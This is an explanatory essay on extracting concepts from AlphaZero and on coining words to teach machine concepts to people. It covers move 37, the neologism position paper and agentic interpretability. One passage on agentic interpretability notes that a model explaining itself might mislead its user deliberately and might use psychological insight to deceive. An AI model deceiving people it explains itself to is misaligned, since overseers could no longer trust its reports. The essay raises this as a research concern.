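# Coining new words for machine concepts and teaching those concepts to people

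## What does it mean for a machine to have a concept people have no word for?

Machine-learning systems play games, sort images and produce text using patterns they learn in training, and some of those patterns may not match any idea people have. Researchers have tried two ways of passing such ideas on. One team extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), and tried to teach them to chess grandmasters. Another proposes coining new words that people would share with language models, the programs behind chatbots. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has worked on both projects. Both assume that a machine can have a concept that people have no word for, and the usual example comes from the board game Go.

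In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles, and won four. The 37th move of the second game was a black stone in open space on the fifth line from the edge. Announcers and many of the players in the room felt it was a mistake, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025). Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commenting live, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else, as one contributor recalls in the LessWrong forum discussion *What was so great about Move 37*. Google put the chance that a human would play the move at 1 in 10,000.

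Anyone can replay move 37 and read about it at length. Within days Kierulf (2016), writing in the American Go E-Journal, called it a "creative shoulder hit". A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. This one was unusual because it was on the fifth line. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) repeats a saying among Go players that the fourth line gives influence (a hold over the surrounding area), the third gives territory, and the second gives only defeat. A shoulder hit on the fifth line lets the opponent take territory along the fourth, and professionals thought that gave away too much. Six months later three professionals published move-by-move commentaries on all five games, together with AlphaGo's own running assessments (American Go E-Journal, 2016).

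Kim (2023) writes in *Alignment and Interpretability* that Go players can perhaps explain AlphaGo's move in retrospect, in pages of detail, but do not know how to generalise it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that AlphaGo may have made the move because it recognised a pattern people had not thought of. The person who opened the LessWrong discussion proposed a demanding test of whether someone has grasped that pattern, in which they look at a series of similar-looking boards and say where, if anywhere, a move of this kind would be good on each.

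Move 37 affected the game less than its reputation suggests. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, still calls it decisive (Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*). The main developer of KataGo, a Go program stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, disagrees in the LessWrong discussion, saying that modern programs' evaluations of the game change little around move 37 and that Black had other moves about as good. The developer's account is better evidence, since anyone can run KataGo on the position. Still, the move was not a bad one. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo's analysis inserts one exchange of stones and then gives the same move.

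### Two overlapping sets

Kim put move 37 into a diagram in 2022, in an invited talk at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. According to the abstract in ICLR's *Beyond interpretability*, the talk's aim was a language that would let people learn from AI. The diagram has two overlapping circles, H for what people know and M for what a machine knows. The overlap, M∩H, is what both know. H−M is what only people know, and M−H is what only the machine knows. Kim placed move 37 in M−H, as AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) records, and said the purpose of a human–AI language was to enlarge the overlap.

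We should expect the circles to differ, because what a system comes to represent depends on its architecture, the examples it encounters, and the tasks and goals of its training. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) notes that this is true of both brains and machines. A Go program and a Go player differ greatly in all of these respects. Researchers at BIFOLD, an institute in Berlin, found more direct evidence when they compared how people and an image-recognition network represent natural images. Visual features clearly dominated semantic ones in the network, but not in people. This difference in emphasis shows that M and H do not coincide, but leaves open whether M contains anything as foreign to people as the idea behind move 37 is supposed to be.

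Superhuman play does not prove that a machine has a new concept. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources of such play: sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not possess. A program that wins only by calculating further ahead has no new concept to teach. Computing power looks like a weak explanation for AlphaGo's move 37. KataGo's developer reports that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, and adds that the variations following it are simple. The hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be worth having 50 or 100 moves later. KataGo is a different, later program, so the figure cannot settle how AlphaGo arrived at the move, but it shows that a network can favor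 the move without a search.

The same developer gives two reasons for caution about M−H. First, top professionals also find moves by feel that strong amateurs would never consider, so what H includes depends on whose knowledge counts, and the machine's advantage looks more like an extension of human skill than a separate kind of knowledge. Second, Go programs excel at adjusting their play to slight differences in the whole position. If move 37 resulted from very many small adjustments, there may be no compact idea behind it for anyone to learn. Hewitt and colleagues are therefore right to say only that AlphaGo "may have had" a general concept.

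Another difficulty is that the diagram's circles do not always hold the same kind of thing. In AIhub's report of the 2022 talk, they hold representations. In 2023 Kim described circles of vocabularies and the concepts that people can express with them. Schut and colleagues use H for the human "vocabulary", which they explain as concepts, knowledge and the capabilities these enable. People can do things they have no words for, so these descriptions are not equivalent.

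### Using, naming and describing

A person or a machine can use a concept, have a word for it, or be able to describe it, and any one of these can occur without the other two. For example, to turn left at speed, a cyclist first turns the handlebars slightly to the right, which tips the bicycle to the left, and then steers into the lean. Nearly all cyclists use this concept, but most have no word for it and would describe it wrongly, because they believe they simply turn the bars left. A child who has overheard the word "countersteering" and knows only that it has something to do with bicycles has the word but can't use or describe the concept. Someone who has never ridden but has watched slow-motion film of cyclists could describe the movements correctly without being able to perform them or knowing that there is a word for them.

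Countersteering is a skill, but it also counts as a concept as Hewitt and colleagues use the term, which includes skills and evaluations. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning something useful for a task with the irrelevant parts removed. In their example, a person who has grasped the concept of a beak can pick out the beaks on birds. Someone could do this without ever having heard the word.

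Go players had a name for the shape of move 37, a fifth-line shoulder hit, and soon had descriptions of this one instance, but neither enabled them to tell when another such move would be good. AlphaGo could use whatever concept it had but couldn't name or describe it, because it output only moves and numerical assessments. KataGo's developer doubts that anyone could give a real explanation of the move in words that did more than satisfy the listener's curiosity. If professionals today have a better feel for such moves, the developer expects that they got it mostly from practice with Go programs and from the styles of play that followed, not from reasons they could state. On that view, people can learn to use a machine's concept without being able to describe it. The study in which grandmasters worked from AlphaZero's moves also used no verbal explanations.

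Language models raise a different problem because they can produce a fluent description of almost anything, even if it doesn't match what the model does.

A neologism is a newly coined word. Hewitt and colleagues use the term only for new words that succeed, such as "doomscroll", and say that an unused word has failed as a neologism. The wider sense is more convenient because it lets us ask whether speakers adopted a given neologism. In the experiments with language models, the neologism is a new item in the model's vocabulary, and the model learns its meaning from examples.

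A lexical gap is the absence of a single word for a concept in a given language. For example, English has no single word for the Korean *jeong*. Kim describes jeong as an attachment between liking and loving that is never romantic and grows with time, so it cannot happen at first sight. This explanation gives English speakers a rough description of the concept, and they can borrow the Korean word to name it. Kim warns that really understanding jeong would also require knowing a good deal about Korean culture.

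A machine-only concept, one that belongs to M−H, has no word in any human language because people do not coin words for ideas they do not have. But a concept can lack a word in one language without being machine-only. English has no word for the Korean concept jeong, yet Korean speakers who know English can explain it, correct a learner's mistakes and say when the learner has understood it. No bilingual speaker can do this for a concept that only AlphaZero has. Hewitt and colleagues therefore distinguish two problems, that people cannot yet refer to the machine's concept concisely and that they do not yet understand it. They argue that a new word solves only the first.

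### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaGo first learned from the games of human experts, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by self-play. In chess, it surpassed Stockfish, then the leading specialised program, within hours. Because AlphaZero used no human games, it learned any human chess concepts it has independently. AIhub reports that it has some, including whether a player can capture the queen.

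AlphaZero consists of two parts that work together. One is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the parameters, take their values from training. It takes a position as input and produces a probability for every legal move, together with an estimate of how the game will end. Researchers call it a policy-value network, "policy" being the term for the move probabilities. (AlphaGo divided this work between two networks, as Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* illustrates.)

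The other part is Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible futures. It starts from the position on the board and follows a line of moves and replies. At each step it favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good estimates so far, and that it has seldom tried. When the line reaches a position new to the search, the network estimates the outcome, and the program uses that estimate to update the average for every move along the line. Then it returns to the start and follows another line. Each line is called a rollout. After many rollouts, every move in the tree has a visit count, which is how often the search tried it, and a value estimate, which is the average of the estimates that followed it. In serious play AlphaZero chooses the move with the most visits.

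In self-play, the system plays a game against itself, and training then adjusts the network's parameters so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's output and its estimates closer to the game's actual result. The network gradually learns to produce without search what previously required looking ahead. A concept may therefore show up in the network, in the lines the search selects, or in both, and Schut and colleagues treat both parts as essential to explaining a move.

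### Activations and directions

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, then applies a simple operation to produce a new list. The list a layer produces for a given input is called its activation. A layer that produces 1,000 numbers turns every chess position or picture into a point in a 1,000-dimensional space.

A concept may correspond to a direction in that space. An earlier method of Kim's, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, finds such directions. Researchers run pictures of striped things through an image-recognition network and record the activations at one layer. They do the same with assorted other pictures, then look for the direction that leads from those activations towards the striped ones. This direction is the concept vector, **v**. For a new picture with activation **z**, the score **v·z**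 = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v_d z_d, where d is the number of entries in **z**, measures how far the picture lies in the striped direction. For example, in a made-up layer of three numbers with **v** = (1, 0, −1), an activation of (3, 2, 1) scores 2 and an activation of (1, 2, 3) scores −2. Researchers can then check whether the network becomes more likely to label a picture "zebra" when the activation moves along **v**.

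Schut and colleagues assume that concepts take this form. The way networks are built gives the assumption some support. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, and **v·z** is a weighted sum, so later layers can directly use anything that lies along a direction. Schut and colleagues call the assumption strong, but point out that researchers have extracted a wide range of complex concepts this way from networks in several fields. They concede that they may miss concepts that a network stores in a more complex way.

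The stripes example also begins with a human word. Somebody had to know what "striped" meant before they could collect the pictures, so the procedure can find only concepts in M∩H. Nobody can gather examples of a machine-only concept in advance, so a search for one has to get its examples from the machine's own behaviour.

### How a language model takes in a word

A language model splits text into word pieces from a fixed list, its vocabulary. A common word such as "bicycle" is usually a single piece, while "countersteering" may be several. The model stores an embedding for each piece, a list of numbers that represents the piece at the model's input. The embeddings pass through many layers, whose activations combine information from the surrounding text. The last layer gives every piece in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model writes by picking a piece, adding it to the text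 and repeating the process.

The embeddings and the layers' weights are all parameters, and ordinary training adjusts them together. Engineers can also freeze some parameters, holding them fixed while training changes others. Hewitt and colleagues use this to add a word to the vocabulary, training only its new embedding and freezing the rest of the model. Any change in the model's behaviour when the new word appears in a prompt must then come from that embedding. Because the layers are unchanged, the new word can only trigger abilities the model already had.

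## Why coin new words instead of describing machine concepts in existing ones?

In 2022, Kim called for a language between people and AI, which she did not expect to look like any human language. According to AIhub, she thought people would probably need many such languages, such as one for construction work and a completely different one for writing. She wanted them to reflect the nature of the machines, as human languages reflect human nature. In her ICLR abstract, she wrote that the language would be imperfect, as all languages are, but useful.

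Three years later Kim made a more modest proposal with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos, that people keep their existing language and add words to it. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, featured their paper, *Position: We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, as a spotlight in July 2025. A position paper argues for a view and need not report results. Hewitt and colleagues do include three small experiments that teach new words to a language model, but they say their case does not depend on any particular method.

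### From different concepts to new words

Hewitt and colleagues start by assuming, mostly without argument, that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts seem to overlap. They expect that a model's notion of sentiment, of good code or of what a text is about would differ from a person's on close inspection. Differences in architecture and training make some mismatch nearly certain, but they don't show that it is too large for ordinary words, since two programmers can discuss good code even when their notions of it differ.

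Hewitt and colleagues next treat understanding AI as a communication problem. People have concepts that they want machines to follow, such as an answer of a certain length, and machines have concepts that people want to learn. They regard understanding and control as often two aspects of the same problem, because people usually communicate with machines to get them to do something. Treating understanding as communication already assumes much of their conclusion. If understanding AI is like understanding a foreigner, words are the obvious tool. If it is more like understanding a disease, measurements, diagrams and equations may work as well, and only the people studying it need to learn the terminology.

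Hewitt and colleagues conclude that coining words is the best way to make progress, based on three problems they have noticed in AI research.

The most obvious problem is that existing words give people no concise way to refer to a concept that only the machine has. Chess players have words such as "fork", for one piece attacking two others at once, and "pin", for a piece that cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Without these words, grandmasters discussing a game would have to describe such situations in full. Hewitt and colleagues expect that people studying AlphaZero will need a similar vocabulary. Since a word alone doesn't bring understanding, they add that a successful neologism names something the learner can understand with help but not yet independently. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky called this range the zone of proximal development.

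Researchers must also decide how much detail to aim for. They already have all the arithmetic that a network performs, but nobody thinks this amounts to understanding it. At the other extreme, saying that AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up pieces for a better position is too vague to help anyone control or trust the program. Hewitt and colleagues argue that successful words fall in between. Nobody has a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table, because nobody else would use it, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys almost nothing. This fairly describes words that have survived, but a newly coined word has not gone through that selection, and its inventor can easily choose the wrong level of detail.

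The last problem is confirmation bias, because people like to find human-looking ideas in machines. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single number inside a language model that rose and fell with a text's sentiment, or how positive or negative it is. They called it the sentiment neuron. It matched human judgments reasonably well on a standard test, so the name was defensible, but it suggests that the model has the same concept as people. Hewitt and colleagues would call the machine's concept sentiment-M, as a reminder that it only overlaps with human sentiment and probably differs from it in systematic ways that nobody has worked out.

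### Objections about scale, maps and abstraction

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the paper, so the four opposing views that Hewitt and colleagues answer are ones they put together themselves.

One objection to coining words is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close on its own. Language models went from barely producing a coherent paragraph to writing poems, code and emails, and larger models might come to share all of our concepts. Hewitt and colleagues answer that the gap seemed to narrow only while machines were catching up with people, and they expect superhuman systems to widen it. They also expect oddities to persist, such as a response changing completely when one meaningless word in the prompt changes. Their answer is a good reason not to count on convergence, but their prediction that the gap will widen is weaker, because a system can surpass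 people by calculating more, without any new concept. They also overlook that a more capable model might explain its concepts better in plain English, even if those concepts moved further from human ones.

Hewitt and colleagues doubt that anyone could map every internal feature of a very large model and what each one does, which some people think researchers need to do. They also point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without coming to understand it. The comparison is imperfect because a wiring diagram leaves out much of what the worm's neurons do. But this difference strengthens their argument, because researchers have always been able to read every number in an artificial network and still don't understand these networks.

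Some specialists have since lowered their ambitions too. Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the mechanisms inside networks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team had given up on complete reverse-engineering in favor of work it can check against practical tasks. He cited a case at the AI company Anthropic where adjusting a model's activations had worked better than more complex methods. This gives the map's critics some support, though Nanda's alternative was not a new vocabulary.

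Hewitt and colleagues also answer people who want as little unexplained abstraction as possible. They ask whether the right level of detail would be layers, single units, the code, the silicon chip or its atoms, and argue that everyone accepts some abstraction because nobody would study a model atom by atom. That is true, but their opponents can agree, since they object only to unexplained abstraction. Detail also matters more for some purposes than for others. Someone checking whether a model ever deceives its users cares about rare exceptions, which a convenient word tends to leave out. At most, the argument justifies using abstractions, which could be equations or concept vectors instead of new words.

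### If a description exists, what does the word add?

The remaining objection is that people may not need new words to understand machines, because they often extend their knowledge by combining familiar words into longer descriptions. Some philosophers hold that people can say anything they can think, and Hewitt and colleagues similarly concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though perhaps at cumbersome length. They reply that the lack of a short word stifles communication. They ask the reader to imagine describing a house every time instead of saying "house", and add that words combine, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

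This reply supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. If a description exists, people can understand the concept with their existing vocabulary, only more slowly. Hewitt and colleagues show this themselves when they explain jeong and the Dutch word *gezelligheid* in English, in 14 and 12 words. They rightly say that "affection" alone would be a poor translation of jeong, but that shows only that one English word is not enough.

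The researchers could have made a better argument from their own experiments, in which nobody has to define the new word, by saying that a word can be useful before anyone has found the right description. American health officials adopted the name AIDS in 1982, the year before scientists isolated the virus that causes it, and doctors used the name to collect and compare cases. A name for a machine's concept could work the same way while people are still working out what the concept is. But a plain label such as "concept 37" would be enough for that, and researchers would not need a word that spreads through the language.

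The value of brevity depends on how often people use the word. Suppose that the description takes d words, the new word replaces it with one, and teaching the new word takes T words. After n uses, the saving exceeds the cost if

n(d − 1) > T.

Saying "jeong" instead of the 14-word description saves 13 words per use. Kim explained jeong to an English-speaking audience in 2023 in 56 words. Four uses save 52 words and five save 65, so by the fifth use the word has saved more words than the explanation took. Five uses in one conversation may save less, because after the first explanation people can say "that feeling", which is only one word longer than "jeong". At one word saved per use, it would take 57 uses to save more words than the explanation took. A new word therefore helps most across many conversations between people who already know it.

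Listeners who need the Korean background that Kim considers necessary to understand the word also need it to understand the 14-word description. Explaining that background is part of teaching the concept, which people have to learn whether or not it has a name. The name adds only the small effort of remembering it. So if the explanation took 5,000 words, they shouldn't be counted against the name, even though counting them would raise the break-even point to 385 uses.

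The formula also expresses what Hewitt and colleagues say about abstraction. A word for one arrangement of chairs would replace a long description, but hardly anyone would use it twice. People use "thing" constantly, but it seldom saves them many words. Brevity matters less in conversations with a language model, because a user can store a long description once and have software insert it into every prompt.

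Combining words can save far more than the formula suggests. If a 14-word description contains two new words that each need a 14-word description, avoiding both takes 12 + 2 × 14 = 40 words. If those descriptions also depend on two new words each, the total rises to 92, and two further levels bring it to 196 and then 404. Mathematics builds terms on other terms like this, and nobody could practise it without the intermediate words. If machine concepts depend on each other as deeply, the "can't" in the title would be fair in practice. Hewitt and colleagues give no evidence that they do, and their example "houseboat" is only one level deep.

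### Does a new label expose ignorance or hide it?

The idea that unfamiliar names keep researchers honest is much older than language models. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues for giving parts of their programs flattering names. In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" assumes what he ought to prove. McDermott advised calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood anything. *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives another of his examples, a program that stores the statement that happiness is a state of mind. The program looks much less impressive when "state of mind" is replaced with "G1073".

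McDermott's remedy is stricter than Hewitt and colleagues'. "G0034" has no familiar associations, while "sentiment-M" still contains the word "sentiment", and people in a hurry will drop the M. But the familiar word also makes the label easy to remember, so anyone who wants people to use a new label has a reason to include one.

Some psychological experiments suggest that even an invented label can make people think they understand more than they do. Aslanov, Sudorgina and Kotov (2022), in *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, repeated an American study with 314 people in Russia. In one story, a man takes an expensive painting from his office because a co-worker jokes that he should have it. Some participants read that he has a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. Others read that he has "Depathapy", followed by the same description. The invented word adds no information, and both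 explanations are circular, but people rated the one with the label more satisfying, 4.97 to 4.32 on a scale from 1 to 7. The original study found a larger gap, 4.40 to 3.40.

When Aslanov and colleagues asked a second group to judge from memory after a week, the difference had disappeared (4.91 to 4.83). The people who had seen the label were still much more inclined to expect the same behaviour from others with the condition. Aslanov and colleagues think the label led people to classify the behaviour as a disease and apply what they knew about diseases. If so, "G0034" should mislead people less than "Depathapy", because "G0034" doesn't resemble any familiar kind of name.

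Real technical terms have a similar effect. Aslanov and Guerra (2023), in *Tautological formal explanations*, asked students in Chile and Russia to rate statements such as "Alcohol promotes cancer because it is a carcinogen". A carcinogen is something that promotes cancer, so the statement explains nothing. The students rated such statements higher than versions that spelled out the repetition, by about one point in Chile and nearly two in Russia. They preferred real explanations to both. Knowing the definition of the term made no clear difference, but the experiment analysed 48 students in each country and could easily have missed a modest one. "The model wrote this because its sentiment-M was high" could likewise satisfy people without explaining anything.

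A person who knows only the label should fail when asked to do something with it. Hewitt and colleagues accept that new words do not guarantee a faithful account of what happens inside a model, and propose judging a word by whether people can communicate something useful with it. Suppose good-M is a model's notion of a good answer, which matches the human notion except that the model prefers longer answers. People who have learned this can ask for a good-M answer that is short and check whether they get one. This test would expose a useless label, but it would not show that people understand the concept, because they can also learn which word gets the result they want without knowing what it means.

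Even a good word can lose its meaning as it spreads. After Kim's 2023 talk, a listener asked how a new vocabulary would avoid being reduced to simpler ideas, and gave the example of p-values, a statistical measure that people regularly misinterpret. Kim said she didn't know, and that researchers need to study people as closely as they study machines.

### A model that teaches its user

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (June 2025), Kim, Hewitt, Nanda and two others put more emphasis on teaching. They want language models to help people understand how the models work through conversation. In this approach, called agentic interpretability, the model takes the initiative over many turns, keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and adjusts its explanations so that the user gradually learns. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods,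 in which researchers examine the network's internal parts.

Their chess example combines the two proposals. They imagine a talking version of AlphaZero teaching a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. The program names a new concept super_chess_37, designs puzzles for this player, explains the idea in small steps and answers questions. The coined word makes the concept easy to refer to, but the player learns it from puzzles and explanations in ordinary language.

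Kim and colleagues also propose testing what the player has learned. The player predicts whether the concept applies to new positions, and researchers compare the predictions with the model's classifications. Someone who has learned only the name would do no better than chance. If researchers cannot obtain the model's classifications, they could measure whether the player's results improve.

A model may not be able to explain its own concepts accurately. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often can't explain why they behave as they do, just as native speakers produce correct sentences without being able to state the rules of grammar. They hope that a person's questions will help both sides discover the answer. In the forum discussion of *Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), a commenter asked how the AI would get a good model of itself. The reply cited research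 on how people come to understand one another, which the commenter noted was a different question. This gap is especially serious for machine-only concepts, because a model could use such a concept in its calculations but explain it using what people have written about similar cases. The user would then learn a familiar human idea under a new name.

A model might also mislead its user deliberately. Kim and colleagues concede that inspective methods may be better for high-stakes safety work, because a conversation can miss important behaviour. They suggest combining inspection with conversation in "open-model surgery", where researchers alter a model's internal activity while questioning it and look for contradictions between its answers and what they see inside. One of the five co-authors wrote in the forum discussion that he did not plan to work on agentic interpretability. He thought the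 ideas were plausibly useful, but worried that models that understood human psychology better would also be better at deceiving people.

Testing the proposal on people would be slow and expensive, and hard to repeat because each user takes the conversation in a different direction. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that language models stand in for the human learners while researchers develop a method, though the aim is still to teach people. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) goes further and designs statistical models for AI agents to read. It also uses language models for testing, and leaves whether people can understand the results to future user studies.

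## How were candidate concepts extracted from AlphaZero?

AlphaZero outputs only moves and numbers, so people have to infer its concepts from the moves it prefers and the activations behind them. Researchers at DeepMind and Google began with concepts that chess players already had. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) fed positions from human games into the network and tried to predict human concepts from weighted sums of its activations. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others came from the formulas Stockfish uses to evaluate things like king safety and threats. The activations predicted many of these concepts at least in part, and AlphaZero had also learned roughly the piece values that beginners are taught.

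Human concepts explained the first half of the network better than the second. Predictions typically improved over roughly the first ten of its 20 layers, then levelled off or got worse. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into recurring patterns without using human labels, and could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Some of these patterns might be ideas that people lack, but they might also be intermediate steps in choosing a move.

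Several of the same researchers then joined Lisa Schut, of the University of Oxford, to look for concepts that people might not have. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint with a long appendix, describes the method. The journal *PNAS* published a shorter version in 2025.

### From a preferred plan to a vector

Schut and colleagues require a concept to be something one player can pass on to another, who then plays better. They look for the concepts behind plans, which are sequences of moves with a purpose. Where Kim's earlier method used striped pictures and other pictures, they use the plans AlphaZero prefers and worse plans, so nobody has to label anything.

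The researchers had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself from a variety of openings, because the trained program would otherwise keep repeating the same game. From these they kept 3,974 positions in which the final network and an earlier version of it chose different moves. The earlier version was 75 points weaker on chess's Elo rating scale. By the standard formula, the final version should take about 61% of the points in a match between them (the preprint gives 68%). Both versions are very strong, so choosing the better move in these positions probably depends on something that AlphaZero learned late in training.

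For each position, AlphaZero's search supplies a preferred rollout and a clearly worse one. Schut and colleagues counted a rollout as worse if its value estimate was at least 0.2 lower, on a scale from −1 to 1, or if the search had visited it markedly less often. They followed both rollouts for five or ten moves, counting each player's turn as a move, and recorded the network's activations along the way. If AlphaZero prefers a plan because it increases some concept, such as the activity of its pieces, the concept vector **v** should satisfy

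**v·z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v·z**ₜ⁻ at every step t,

where **z**ₜ⁺ is the activation after t moves of the preferred plan and **z**ₜ⁻ the activation after t moves of the worse one. If the plan's purpose is to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

Many vectors satisfy these inequalities. The method picks the one with the smallest L1 norm, |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|, which favours vectors made up mostly of zeros. Schut and colleagues use this criterion to formalise the requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant.

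Taken literally, the published formula always returns a vector of zeros. If every entry of **v** is zero, both sides of every inequality are zero, so all of them hold, and no vector has a smaller norm. In the preprint's appendix, Schut and colleagues repeat the inequality for several sets of known concepts and add only that they used a standard solver from the software package cvxpy. Their vectors cannot all have been zero, because a zero vector would have passed all their tests on known concepts and some of their vectors failed. The usual remedy is to require a fixed margin, such as **v·z**⁺ − **v·z**⁻ ≥ 1, and they may well have done this without mentioning it. The choice of 1 affects only the length of the vector.

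For example, suppose a layer has just two numbers and there is one comparison, in which the preferred activation minus the worse one is (2, −1). With a margin of 1, the vector **v** must satisfy 2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1. The smallest solution that uses only the first number is (0.5, 0), with an L1 norm of 0.5. The smallest that uses only the second is (0, −1), with a norm of 1. Any solution that uses both has a norm above 0.5, so the answer is **v** = (0.5, 0). Minimising the vector's ordinary length instead would give (0.4, −0.2), which uses both numbers.

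Now add a second comparison, with a difference of (0.5, 2). The vector (0.5, 0) scores only 0.25 on it, which is less than the margin. Using the first number alone would now take v₁ = 2. The second number cannot do the job alone, because one comparison needs it to be negative and the other needs it to be positive. The cheapest solution meets both margins exactly:

2v₁ − v₂ = 1 and 0.5v₁ + 2v₂ = 1, so **v** = (2/3, 1/3).

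Its norm is 1. The extra comparison has ruled out the simpler vector, which fitted the first comparison but not the second.

Schut and colleagues add comparisons for the same reason, hoping to exclude vectors that fit by accident or mix several concepts. Besides a worse plan that starts from the original position, they use worse plans that leave the preferred line one move later, two moves later and so on. But the formula appears to cover one starting position at a time, which gives fewer than 50 useful inequalities even for a ten-move plan. Layer 19, which they mostly study, has 16,384 numbers, 256 for each square of the board. A vector with fewer than 50 non-zero entries can always satisfy so few inequalities at the smallest possible norm, and it may not mean anything in another position. Schut and colleagues expected many of their vectors to represent known concepts or to apply to a single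 position.

A vector that represents only how well the player is doing would fit almost every comparison but teach a grandmaster nothing. It would fit because preferred and worse plans differ in this respect, and layer 19 must contain the information because AlphaZero computes its estimate of the result from that layer.

### What a straight direction can miss

The method can find a concept only if a weighted sum separates the positions that have it from those that don't. Suppose a concept is present when exactly one of two numbers is 1, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) have it while (0, 0) and (1, 1) do not. The weight on the first number, v₁, must be positive for (1, 0) to score higher than (0, 0), but negative for (0, 1) to score higher than (1, 1). No vector meets both conditions, although a network with one more layer could recognise the concept easily.

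Preferring zeros also assumes that a concept depends on only a few of the numbers in the layer. If AlphaZero represents a concept across thousands of them, the smallest-norm vector may pick out a few that happen to be sufficient in one position. Schut and colleagues also looked for only one concept per plan, though they acknowledge that a plan may involve several. Missing some concepts does no harm, because the project needs only a few good ones. Vectors that look like concepts but aren't are a bigger problem, and the filters have to remove them.

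### Can an earlier AlphaZero learn it?

For each candidate vector, Schut and colleagues searched 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games for prototypes, which are positions that serve as examples of the concept. They ran AlphaZero's search on each position and kept those in which the vector scored AlphaZero's preferred plan at least as high as a worse one at every step. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero withdraws the queen and begins moving its pieces to the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage. The method produces a vector and a set of examples, but no name or description. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept in this example as manoeuvres that span the board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

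Even a meaningless vector will have some prototypes by chance. For a five-move plan, the researchers sometimes compared only one player's turns, which leaves two or three comparisons. If each comparison were a coin flip, all three would pass one time in eight. The researchers therefore tested whether the prototypes had anything in common by checking whether studying some of them helps a learner with the others.

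The learner is a checkpoint, a copy of AlphaZero's network saved earlier in its training. For each concept, Schut and colleagues choose the latest checkpoint that agrees with the final network's first choice of move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. This student can play chess but usually misses what these positions require. They divide the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. On the training set, the student adjusts its parameters to reduce its divergence from the teacher's move probabilities,

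Σ p_teacher × ln(p_teacher / p_student),

summed over the possible moves. If the teacher gives two moves 80% and 20% and the student gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.19. It falls to zero when their probabilities match. The researchers then count how often student and teacher choose the same move on the test set.

Any lesson from a much stronger player might help, so for comparison a second student studies random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with AlphaZero's moves as the answers. In the published examples, the students that had studied prototypes did much better on new prototypes. After 50 passes through a small training set, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play.

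However, these students also did better than the others on random positions, so part of their advantage was general, perhaps because the prototypes were more instructive chess positions. The evidence for a specific concept is that, according to the preprint, the students gained even more on the prototypes than on random positions. This difference is smaller than the gap between the two groups of students. The comparison should still detect a vector for "this is going well", because almost any position would count as a prototype of it, and studying its prototypes would be much like studying random positions.

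This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate vectors. Schut and colleagues give the figure in the same sentence as the rule for choosing a student, so it is unclear how many candidates failed because no checkpoint was suitable as a student and how many because the student didn't learn.

The test also treats AlphaZero's first choice as the only right answer, even if another move is as good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and compared the networks on a well-known position in the Ruy Lopez opening. Two networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a similar probability to a different reply. Many experts consider the two moves equally good. The test can therefore mark a student wrong for a reasonable move, and what the student learns from prototypes may be partly specific to one copy of AlphaZero.

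### Is it missing from human games?

Grandmasters may already know an idea that an earlier AlphaZero lacked. To estimate what people know, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and the same number from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network, then compared the two sets of activations.

They began by computing the rank of each set, which is the number of independent directions in which its activations vary. For example, if a layer has three numbers and the third always equals the sum of the first two, the rank is at most two. The table gives the ranks for the input and four layers. After layer 19, the network splits into a branch that estimates the result, which includes layers 20 and 21, and a branch that chooses a move, which includes layer 23.

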